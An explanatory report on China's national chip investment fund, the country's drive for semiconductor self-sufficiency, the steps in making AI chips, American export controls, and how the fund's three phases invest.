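# China's national chip fund, its drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency, and their effect on AI competition

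## What is an AI chip made of, and which steps can China not yet do alone?

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, is a state-owned investor in Chinese chip companies. The government launched it in three phases, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. It is part of a wider policy of semiconductor self-sufficiency, through which China hopes to make the chips it now imports.

AI chips are a small, expensive class of processors built to train or run AI models. Most chips have little to do with AI and go into products such as cars, phones and washing machines. Export controls, mainly American, limit China's purchases of AI chips, their memory and the machines that make them. No country currently makes the best AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC prints them in Taiwan on Dutch machines, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. China is trying to do all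 of these steps domestically.

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or a finished package with several dies inside. An AI chip is a package. Its logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of memory dies beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supply it with data. The logic die and the HBM sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires that connect them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM, according to a guide to AI chip components by the research group Epoch AI. The table shows the steps in making such a chip, from design to data centre.

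| Step | World leader | Main Chinese firms | How far China can do it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US) | Empyrean | Behind; covers only part of the work |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Huawei | Three to four years behind in chip performance |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Prototypes only | Not at all |
| Immersion DUV lithography machines | ASML | SMEE, Aishengna | Generations behind; first machines on trial |
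| Etching and deposition tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura | Behind, but far closer than in lithography |
| Making logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC | About two generations behind, on imported machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | CXMT | One or two generations behind, with low yields |
| Flash storage | Samsung (South Korea) | YMTC | Near the frontier |
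| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | Strong in ordinary work, unproven on the largest packages |
| Data-centre systems | Nvidia | Huawei | Competitive in size, behind in software |

### Designing and printing the logic die

Two logic dies of 400 mm² each, the size Huawei now uses, can hold up to 90 billion transistors at the density of the best Chinese process. Design software lays out the transistors from an engineer's description of the circuit and checks that signals arrive on time. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier of this software, has long been strongest in analogue circuits, which are designed differently from the digital logic of an AI chip. In March 2026 Empyrean's head joined the leaders of the memory maker YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, and a co-founder of SMIC, in calling China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese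 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds the die in layers on a silicon wafer, a disc 300 mm across. For each layer, one machine spreads a light-sensitive film called photoresist, and a lithography scanner projects the circuit pattern onto it. Etching tools then cut that pattern into the material below, deposition tools add a film of metal or insulator, and the cycle repeats. Each generation of this technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres. The names no longer match any real dimension, but a smaller number usually means more transistors in the same area.

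The wavelength of the scanner's light largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nm, and "immersion" versions put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm. They cost $150–400 million each, contain more than 100,000 parts and come only from ASML, according to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019.

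A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer patterns than a single DUV exposure allows by using multi-patterning, which splits one dense layer into several sparser patterns and prints them in turn. A 7 nm process that relies on DUV needs about 19 multi-patterning masks for the lower layers of the chip, while a similar process with EUV needs about 10, according to a comparison cited in Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Each extra exposure takes scanner time and adds another chance to misalign the pattern.

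SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made a lot of progress with this method. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC's newest process, N+3, matches the density of TSMC's N6, a late version of 7 nm. The chip's closest wires are 32.5 nm apart, tighter than the 36 nm in Intel's latest processors, though the team calls that comparison cherry-picked. Density depends on more than wire spacing. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* places N+3 significantly behind the 5 nm nodes of TSMC and Samsung, and Epoch AI puts it at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

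SMIC does all this on foreign machines. Dutch and American rules restrict sales of advanced DUV scanners only to named Chinese companies, so others can still buy them, and ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. China can therefore make chips that it could not make alone, and it depends on foreign suppliers most for lithography.

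### The missing scanner

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has started producing immersion DUV machines, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The company absorbed teams from the scanner maker SMEE and from a start-up with ties to Huawei. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. ASML's flagship exposes 330 wafers an hour, but Aishengna has not published a speed for its machines. The first ones go to SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT for testing on the line, and are still well short of volume production.

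It is also unclear how much of these machines is made in China. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports SMEE's claim that domestic suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its new wafer scanners, and that the machines are moving into volume production. Yet Tom's Hardware reported in August that many critical parts of the Aishengna machine come from Japan, and that delays there explain the small output. Both could be true, since SMEE also sells simpler scanners. The share of domestic components is a poor guide to self-sufficiency, because the remainder may include the laser or the lens.

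The lasers, optics and chemicals used in lithography are hard to replace. Three foreign firms, Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, hold over 80% of the market for the lasers, and Zeiss in Germany makes all of ASML's projection optics. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to Tom's Hardware, while Tokyo Electron sells around 90% of the machines that spread and develop it. Even a working Chinese scanner would still depend on Japanese chemicals and a Japanese machine to apply them.

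Any estimate of how long the rest will take is guesswork. The global industry took 30 years to get from its first DUV research tool, in 1988, to commercial 7 nm chips in 2018. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* projects such intervals forward from SMEE's milestones and gives 2035 as its median date for a commercially viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm. This method may be too pessimistic, since a latecomer can hire experienced engineers and take apart machines that already work.

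The evidence for EUV is thinner still. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source, while ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. Li (2026) estimated in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the device was three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a scanner.

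Chinese toolmakers are stronger in etching and deposition than in lithography. Naura, which makes etching and deposition equipment among other products, was the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, and its rival AMEC is growing fast. Domestic suppliers won more than 40% of Chinese purchases in both etching and thin-film deposition that year, according to industry-association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. In lithography they won 18%, mostly with machines for older chips and for packaging.

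### Why large dies fail more often

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Dust and process faults leave defects scattered over the surface, and one in the wrong place can ruin a die. If the defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A catches D × A of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is

yield = exp(−D × A).

Yield falls exponentially as die area increases. Doubling the area squares the yield, so 50% becomes 25%. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip would yield only 12% on an 800 mm² die, which is close to the largest a scanner can print.

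Huawei's recent designs follow this logic. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and many of those dies reportedly came from TSMC. The Ascend 950 of 2026 relies much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm². The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's defect density at 7 nm at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly double TSMC's on its N5 and N6 processes. The table applies the formula to both densities and to the one implied by the phone-chip example.

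| Assumed defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Yield at 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC) | 63% | 76% |
| 0.14 (SMIC, as estimated) | 39% | 57% |
| 0.26 (phone-chip example) | 18% | 35% |

In the middle row, a wafer has room for about 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring losses at the rim. About 42 of the larger dies or 101 of the smaller ones would work, enough for 21 or 50 chips at two dies per chip. Each chip made from the smaller dies has 40% less silicon to compute with, but the wafer yields 45% more working silicon in total. On TSMC's cleaner process, switching to smaller dies would add only about 20%, so the switch helps the weaker foundry more.

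The formula is a simplification, because real defects cluster and designers rescue many damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. Published yields are also hard to compare. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite yields below 50% for SMIC at 7 nm against 90% for TSMC, and add that the figure depends on the design. At TSMC's 0.07 defects per square centimetre, a 90% yield implies a die of only 150 mm². SMIC, at 0.14, would reach 81% on the same die. Either SMIC's process had many more defects when those yields were reported, or the two percentages describe different chips.

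### Memory, packaging and the data centre

HBM stacks memory dies vertically so that data can reach the processor over a very wide connection. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all of it. CXMT, the main Chinese maker, ranks fourth in the world in ordinary memory, with 10% of revenue, but it is weaker at stacking. The company planned to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, although only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to people quoted in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

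A stack works only if every layer does, so small losses in each layer compound. If each of twelve layers survives 97% of the time, 69% of the stacks work; at 90% a layer, 28% do. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from either company, but they suggest that CXMT may be closer to SK Hynix in yield per layer than in yield of finished stacks. CXMT's product is also slower than the generation it is named for, and in tests it performed more like the older HBM3. That may be why Reuters puts CXMT at least one generation behind Samsung, which already sells HBM4, while Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind.

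Packaging joins logic and memory on the interposer. It matters more as chips grow, because a single logic die cannot exceed about 850 mm² and designers must join several to make a larger chip. China is strong in packaging, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. Export controls are also looser for this step. They do not cover most of the machines that align and bond dies, though they do cover the tools that fill vertical connections with copper. The risk is that failures are expensive, because a bad package wastes logic dies and memory that had each passed their own tests. Epoch AI assumes that one in five of Huawei's earlier Ascend packages failed.

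In the data centre, thousands of chips work as one machine, so the links between them also matter. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in a rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 across 16 racks, using more chips to make up for the weaker performance of each one. YMTC's flash memory can store the data, and its factories already use hybrid bonding, which joins pieces of silicon copper to copper and which Huawei wants for future processors. The weak point at this stage is software. Blablová and Rahman report that developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and poorly documented, whereas Nvidia has refined its own for over fifteen years.

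### What the chips are for, and how to count them

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. Training passes vast amounts of text or images through a model in batches and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, after each one. A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train it on more data, or test more ideas before committing to one.

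Serving a model to users also takes compute, in two stages. The chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each piece. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can produce at most 40 pieces a second for a single user, and one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can produce at most 16, no matter how fast either does arithmetic. These are the memory speeds of the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei intends the slower version, which probably lacks HBM, for the prompt stage.

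Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as half an H100. The older 910C cannot natively do 8-bit arithmetic, so the comparison uses 16-bit speeds, and the chip counts as about three quarters of an H100. The newer chip scores lower because it has less silicon and because the unit doesn't count the 4-bit format, in which it runs twice as fast. The unit also leaves out memory, networking and software, where a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip with the same score can perform very differently.

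## Why does China want to make its own chips?

The Chinese government has wanted a domestic chip industry for decades, but its reasons have changed. In 2000 it set a goal of making half of China's chips at home by 2010, but missed it, according to Yamada's (山田) 2014 news report on SMIC, *中芯国际追赶行业领先技术*. The current drive began in June 2014, when officials worried mainly about the cost of imports and the security of foreign hardware. The fear of losing access to foreign chips grew much stronger after 2018, when the United States began to cut off Chinese companies. AI became a major reason after that.

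### The official goals

China's cabinet, the State Council, published guidelines for the integrated circuit (chip) industry on 24 June 2014. China Daily (2014) reported plans for a new leading group of senior officials to coordinate policy and a new national investment fund, which became the Big Fund. The government complained in the full text, *国家集成电路产业发展推进纲要*, released by the industry ministry (MIIT), that chipmakers struggled to raise money, innovated too little and were out of touch with market demand. It wanted 28 nm chips in volume production by 2015 and 14 nm chips by 2020. By 2030 the main parts of the industry were to reach an advanced international level. Sales were to exceed 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then grow by more than 20% a year, which SEMI, the industry's global trade association, calculates would take them above 870 billion yuan in 2020.

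In the guidelines, the government set no target rate for self-sufficiency and invited foreign chipmakers to build research centres and factories in China. It also encouraged Chinese firms to work with Taiwanese ones. It wanted Chinese tools and materials to be good enough for foreign factories to buy by 2020, or to enter "the international procurement system", as The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) translates it.

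The best-known targets, 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025, come from the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015), a ten-year plan to upgrade manufacturing. They appear in a box about basic industrial capability and cover "core basic components" and "key basic materials" for products such as spacecraft, telecoms equipment, trains and household appliances. The Chinese wording includes electronic components, so chips probably count, but the box has no separate target for them. USITO, which represents American technology companies in Beijing, describes the targets the same way in *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*.

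Other analysts soon turned these figures into targets for chips. Chai's *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020* did so in 2016, as did a later SEMI China industry report. According to the South China Morning Post, Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, gave the second figure as 75% for key components.

China's chip targets are in the State Strategic Advisory Committee's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). The committee, which a vice premier leads, expected Chinese output to meet 41% of domestic demand in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. Its 2017 revision raised the 2020 figure to 58% and the 2030 figure to 80%. The roadmap is not binding, and Kim and VerWey, who worked at the US International Trade Commission, called it "wildly optimistic" in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap* (2019). They calculated that under the revised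 version, factories in China would supply 57% of the world's chips by 2030. The committee also assumed that China's share of world chip purchases would rise from 53% to 70%, although higher wages were already pushing electronics assembly towards Southeast Asia.

The 14th five-year plan, for 2021–2025, has no such percentage for chips. It lists them among seven frontier technologies, after AI and quantum information, and sets research tasks in design software, equipment, materials, advanced processes and memory. The government also promised in the plan to improve its "new whole-nation system". The phrase recalls the campaigns in which China built nuclear weapons and satellites by assigning scientists and factories to a single goal. "New" refers to the use of markets. The state chooses the problems and pays for much of the work, while companies are supposed to compete and sell the results.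 In September 2022 a Communist Party commission under Xi Jinping adopted a document on using this system for "key core technologies", the official term for technologies in which China depends on foreigners.

In the 15th plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026, the government promised "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, high-end instruments and other core technologies. According to *Weekly China Insight* (2026), published by the consultancy Kreab, the plan mentions AI far more often than chips and has a separate chapter on computing power. Kreab interprets this as a shift from judging success mainly by chip self-sufficiency to using the technology throughout the economy. However, word counts are weak evidence of priorities, and more computing power requires more chips, whether domestic or imported.

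### From the import bill to AI

In 2014 the simplest argument for a domestic chip industry was the import bill. China imported about $256 billion of semiconductors in 2013, more than it spent on oil, according to Yamada. Li puts the 2018 bill at about $320 billion, compared with $240 billion for crude oil. These comparisons exaggerate the burden, because many of the chips leave China again inside phones and computers. Kim and VerWey cite a McKinsey estimate that foreign companies such as Apple bought 59% of the chips used in China in 2017. Counting only chips in devices that stay in the country, China consumed about 20% of the world's chips, far less than the 53% given in the roadmap.

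More broadly, China wants to move its industry into higher-value work. In *Made in China 2025*, the State Council called Chinese manufacturing "large but not strong" and warned of a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries rebuilding their factories and poorer ones attracting industry. Packaging was an early Chinese strength in chips, but it adds only about 10% of a chip's value, while making the die adds about 45%, according to industry estimates that Kim and VerWey cite. Designers also take a large share. American companies earned about half of the industry's revenue in 2016, although only 13% of the world's production capacity was in the United States.

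Security in the 2014 guidelines mostly means information security. The worry was that foreign hardware might let a foreign government spy on China or disrupt its networks. The government promised to buy "secure and reliable" chips and software for public projects. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance programmes a year earlier probably strengthened this motive, although the guidelines do not mention them.

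China was also already worried about being cut off from foreign supplies. One aim of *Made in China 2025* was to reduce other countries' control over those supplies. Foreign limits on chipmaking tools long predated the trade war. According to the trade site EEWorld, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 countries, typically sold China tools about three generations behind the best available.

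It is debatable how much self-reliance mattered before the United States began to punish Chinese companies. In *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for the German research institute MERICS, Mischer argues that self-reliance and supply-chain security fully emerged as priorities only after 2015. The invitation to foreign chipmakers in 2014 fits this view. But the advisory committee's 2015 roadmap already listed self-sufficiency and national security among the industry's "greatest needs and motivations". The later restrictions made an existing goal more urgent and foreign-owned factories a less attractive way to reach it.

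Military need is hard to separate from the other motives, because Chinese planners combine military and civilian goals. In 2015 the State Council listed defence among its reasons for improving manufacturing, and the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* says the latest plan's priorities are jointly developed for civilian and military purposes. But most weapons use small numbers of older chips, which a few protected factories could supply at almost any cost. Military need can therefore explain why China wants some domestic production, but not why it wants to supply 75% or 80% of a market that is mostly for civilian electronics. AI is an exception, since armed forces that want to train large models need the same processors as civilian developers.

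AI had almost no place in the original policy. The 2014 guidelines cover cloud computing and big data but do not mention AI. The chip chapter of the 2015 roadmap covers server processors, memory and reprogrammable chips, but not AI chips. In 2017 the State Council published a separate plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American controls linked the two policies in October 2022 by blocking the chips that Chinese AI developers most wanted. By 2026 the tone of Chinese policy had changed too. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence in the new plan. It quotes Meicen Sun, a scholar, who recalls that Chinese science policymakers were still talking about catching up five years earlier.

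### What counts as self-sufficient

The self-sufficiency rate looks like a simple fraction:

rate = chips made in China ÷ chips used in China.

Analysts disagree about what belongs in each half of the ratio. Suppose companies in China buy $100 billion of chips in a year and put $60 billion of them into devices for export and $40 billion into devices that stay in the country. Factories in China make $30 billion of chips, $18 billion in foreign-owned plants and $12 billion in Chinese-owned plants. The table shows the four possible rates.

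| Output counted | Divided by all chips bought in China ($100 billion) | Divided by chips that stay in China ($40 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All factories in China ($30 billion) | 30% | 75% |
| Chinese-owned factories only ($12 billion) | 12% | 30% |

With the same factories, China is 12% or 75% self-sufficient in chips, depending on how self-sufficiency is measured. Counting chips instead of dollars gives another figure. If chips from Chinese-owned plants cost 50 cents each and all others cost $4, Chinese firms supply 24 billion of the 46 billion chips bought in China, which is 52% of the chips but 12% of the spending.

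Real estimates vary almost as much. Yamada reports that the China Semiconductor Industry Association put the domestic share at 38.3% in 2013, but that figure included the Chinese factories of Intel and other foreign companies. An analyst at the research firm IHS iSuppli put the share of Chinese-owned firms below 20%. The roadmap's targets also seem to include foreign-owned plants, since Kim and VerWey show that its figures only add up that way. In theory, Samsung and TSMC could meet China's target for it by building more factories there.

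Ownership does not explain every gap between the estimates. The revised roadmap puts Chinese output at $65.3 billion in 2016, or 33% of demand. The research firm IC Insights counted only $23.8 billion in 2018, or 15.3% of a $155 billion market, though it also included foreign-owned plants. Double counting is a likely reason. Kim and VerWey think the roadmap's figures come from the Chinese industry association, and SEMI explains that China's industry revenue is the sum of sales by design companies, foundries and packaging firms. If a designer pays a foundry $40 and a packaging firm $10 for a chip, then sells it for $100, the industry records $150 of revenue. The industry total also includes chips that Chinese companies design but have made by TSMC in Taiwan.

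These differences make it risky to compare figures from different years. Thirteen leaders of the Chinese chip industry have proposed a self-sufficiency rate of 80% by 2030, up from about 33% in 2024, according to All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs*. This is not an official target, though it matches the revised roadmap. The roadmap's starting point for 2016 was also 33%. Either domestic output only kept pace with demand from 2016 to 2024, or the two figures measure different things.

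An average over all chips is also a poor guide to AI, because China could make most of the simple chips in its cars and appliances and still import every AI processor. The average leaves out tools too, so an AI chip from SMIC counts as Chinese even though a Dutch scanner printed it. The 2015 roadmap therefore has separate goals for equipment. Chinese firms were to supply half of the tools for 90–32 nm production, and later half of those for 20–14 nm.

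Some analysts reject percentages as a measure of self-sufficiency. Electronic Specifier's *China's MIC 2025 results for ICs predicted to fall short* argues that no rate below 100% is close to self-sufficiency, because the lack of one cheap chip, chemical or gas can stop production of a whole product. This objection is strong if China expects a sudden and complete cut-off, but weaker if it expects partial restrictions, because each domestic supplier then leaves foreign governments with one less thing to withhold, and stockpiles can cover a few gaps for a while.

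The best measure of China's progress toward self-sufficiency depends on the motive. Any chip factory in China reduces the import bill, whoever owns it. Industrial upgrading depends more on ownership, because foreign companies can take their profits home and invest them there. For protection against a cut-off, the weakest part of the supply chain, currently lithography, matters more than the average. For AI, the relevant figure is the number of advanced processors China can make, together with the memory they need.

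### Foreign restrictions since 2018

The United States has led the restrictions, and China already had a relevant policy in place before each step.

| Foreign restriction | Chinese policies that came before it |
|---|---|
| Ban on sales to ZTE, April 2018 | The 2014 guidelines, the Big Fund's first phase, *Made in China 2025* and its revised roadmap |
| Limits on sales to Huawei, May 2019 | The same policies, with a second phase of the fund in preparation |
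| Limits on chips made abroad for Huawei, May and August 2020 | The fund's second phase (October 2019); new chip and software policies (4 August 2020) |
| Controls on AI chips and tools, October 2022 | The 14th five-year plan (March 2021); the whole-nation document (September 2022) |
| Tighter controls, October 2023 | A new Party commission for science and technology (March 2023) |
| Controls on HBM and more tools, December 2024 | The fund's third phase (May 2024) |
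| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | A 60-billion-yuan AI investment fund (January 2025) |
| Looser rule for the H200, January 2026 | The Party's recommendations for the 15th five-year plan (October 2025) |

The drive began before the restrictions, so they can't have started it, but they may have helped it grow, since each Chinese policy after 2018 also followed an earlier restriction. China's drive also influenced American policy. American trade officials cited China's plan for a "closed-loop" chip industry in their 2018 complaint about its trade practices, before most of the export controls existed.

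ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, was the first large Chinese company to lose its American suppliers. The US Commerce Department banned sales to it in April 2018 because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. The Trump administration lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board.

Huawei was harder to cut off. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Huawei could still have TSMC make the chips it designed, so in May 2020 the department extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. TSMC, which used such tools like every other advanced foundry, stopped taking Huawei's orders. A second rule, on 17 August, closed most of the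 remaining gaps by covering chips that other companies had designed. On 4 August China's State Council had issued a new package of support for the chip and software industries, following earlier ones, according to SESEC (2020), a European project on Chinese standards. SMIC joined the Entity List in December 2020.

The controls of October 2022 applied to all of China. For AI chips, the department used a score:

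score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

The limit was 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. But the rule covered only chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection condition and added a limit on performance per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scores only about 2,400, so it is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it much better at writing answers.

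The 2022 controls also covered American tools for making advanced memory chips and logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, added 24 types of tools to the controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. By then the controls covered nearly every stage of making AI chips at which China still relied on foreign suppliers.

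American policy on finished chips became less consistent in 2025. In April the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%.

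The Commerce Department put this decision into a rule in January 2026. It used to refuse almost all such licences, but now reviews applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and read memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has the same score as the H100 and reads memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second, so it qualifies for this review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the department had approved sales of the H200 to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

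## How does the national fund work, and what has it bought?

The Big Fund spends most of its money buying stakes in chip companies, usually of less than half, which it holds for several years and then sells. It is one of many Chinese government guidance funds, which buy stakes in companies or in other funds to advance industrial policy. Each of the Big Fund's three phases is a separate company with its own shareholders and accounts, and all three can own part of the same factory.

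### From pledge to sale

The shareholders in each phase of the fund pledge money, and the total pledged is the phase's registered capital. Phase I started in September 2014 with pledges of 5.8 billion yuan from nine shareholders. By the end of that year, 16 shareholders had pledged 98.7 billion yuan, according to SMIC's *发行股份购买资产暨关联交易报告书* (2026), a report on a share issue in which the fund took part. The figure usually given for Phase I, 138.7 billion yuan, is 40 billion higher, apparently because it includes preference shares, whose holders are paid before ordinary shareholders.

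The board of each phase sets its strategy and approves large deals. For the first two phases, the management company Sino IC Capital finds and negotiates deals and manages the stakes. China Development Bank, a state bank that finances government priorities, owns 45% of the company, according to Caixin Global's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into 'Big Fund III' to Boost Chip Development* (2024). The finance and industry ministries oversee the fund. SMIC reports that Phase I has no controlling shareholder. No single shareholder controls the votes, but almost all the voting shareholders are state bodies.

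Phase I's board approved the fund's first purchase of Hua Hong shares in December 2017. Hua Hong signed the agreement in January 2018, and its shareholders approved it in February. In November the fund received 242 million new shares at HK$12.90 each, or about HK$3.1 billion. Because the shares were new, the money went to Hua Hong rather than to an existing shareholder.

The fund gets some influence in return, but rarely control. Its first investment in SMIC, also about HK$3.1 billion, gave it the right to nominate one director (SMIC, 2015). SMIC could use the money for equipment, debts or general expenses. Huang Dengshan, a current SMIC director, is also a vice-president at all three phases of the fund and has to abstain when SMIC's board votes on deals with them.

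Phase I has reached the selling stage. Analysts at Minsheng Securities, cited in Caixin Global's *SMIC Buys Out Chip Unit for $5.8 Billion in Consolidation Push* (2025), say it has passed its normal period for recovering money and needs to withdraw state capital and reuse it. In 2024 its investment activities brought in 16.4 billion yuan more cash than they used. In December 2025 it cut its registered capital by 18 billion yuan, to 80.7 billion. Funds often make such cuts to return money to shareholders. A Shanghai chip fund in which Phase I has a 10.5% stake paid out 3.7 billion yuan this way in 2024 and 2025. If Phase I paid out its own reduction at face value, the Finance Ministry's share was about 6.6 billion yuan.

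On paper, Phase I has done well. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of 198 billion yuan, twice its registered capital, and it made a profit of 26.6 billion yuan that year. These accounts are unaudited, and much of the profit may come from higher share prices. Such gains can be large. At the end of 2025, Phase II owned 48.3 million of Hua Hong's Shanghai-listed shares, which cost 2.5 billion yuan at the 2023 issue price of 52 yuan. The share price was 250 yuan on 1 September 2026, according to *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线* (陈, 2026), so the same shares were then worth 12.1 billion yuan. The fund would probably get less if it sold them all at once.

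### Who loses if a factory fails

Buying shares differs from giving a grant or a loan. Suppose a factory costs 10 billion yuan, of which banks lend 4 billion, private owners put in 4.5 billion and the state provides the remaining 1.5 billion. The table shows how much the state would recover, excluding interest and dividends, if the owners later sold the factory at each of three prices.

| Form of state support | Sold for 3 billion yuan | Sold for 7 billion yuan | Sold for 16 billion yuan |
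|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan | 0.8 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Shares (25% of the total) | 0 | 0.75 billion | 3 billion |

Lenders are paid first, so shareholders lose everything at the lowest price and half their investment at the middle one, but they gain the most if the factory does well. With a grant, all the later gain goes to the private owners.

Selling shares is a good way to fund chip factories because their costs come early, and shareholders can wait for a return while lenders would want interest throughout. Depreciation, the equipment's loss of value over time, often makes up more than half of production costs, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026). Companies usually spread this cost over five to seven years. SMIC's older Beijing subsidiary, SMIC North, opened its first lines in 2013–2014 and a second group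 after 2016. Its profit rose from 585 million yuan in 2023 to 1.68 billion in 2024, as much of its equipment reached the end of that period.

This patience may also be a subsidy. If a private investor would have demanded a lower share price or a faster return, the company benefits from the difference. That benefit is hard to measure because nobody knows what terms the company could have got elsewhere.

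When a stake loses value, the fund's shareholders bear the loss in proportion to their holdings. If Phase III lost 10 billion yuan, the Finance Ministry would lose 1.7 billion and six state banks would lose a combined 3.3 billion. The manager, Sino IC Capital, owns only 0.12% of Phase I, so a loss of 1 billion yuan there would cost it 1.2 million as a shareholder. This small stake gives it a weak incentive to choose investments carefully. Corruption investigations into the fund's managers interrupted its deals for several months in 2022.

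Some state investors protect themselves better. A China Development Bank vehicle is buying 14% of Hua Hong's newest factory company in Wuxi, and a Hua Hong subsidiary has granted it a right of redemption, according to Zhitong Finance's *Huahong Hongli (01347) entered into a joint venture investment agreement* (2026). The vehicle can therefore have its stake bought back, which makes the investment more like a loan. Zhitong Finance mentions no such right for the Big Fund, which is buying 15% of the same company.

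### The three phases

Each phase is larger than the one before and relies on different shareholders.

| | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2014 | October 2019 | May 2024 |
| Size | 138.7 billion yuan | 204.1 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan |
| Number of shareholders | 16 | 28 | 19 |
| Finance Ministry's share | 36.5% | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| Other large shareholders | China Development Bank's investment arm (22.3%), China Tobacco (11.1%), the Beijing investor E-Town (10.1%) | China Development Bank's investment arm (10.8%); China Tobacco and investors from Shanghai, Chengdu, Wuhan and Zhejiang (7.35% each) | Six state banks (33.1% together), China Development Bank's investment arm (10.5%), the Shanghai investor Guosheng (8.7%) |
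| Term | Main investments 2014–2019, now selling | Main investments 2019–2024 | 15 years, to 2039 |
| Priorities | Factories, then design and packaging | Factories, then tools and materials | Tools, materials, large factories, HBM and AI |

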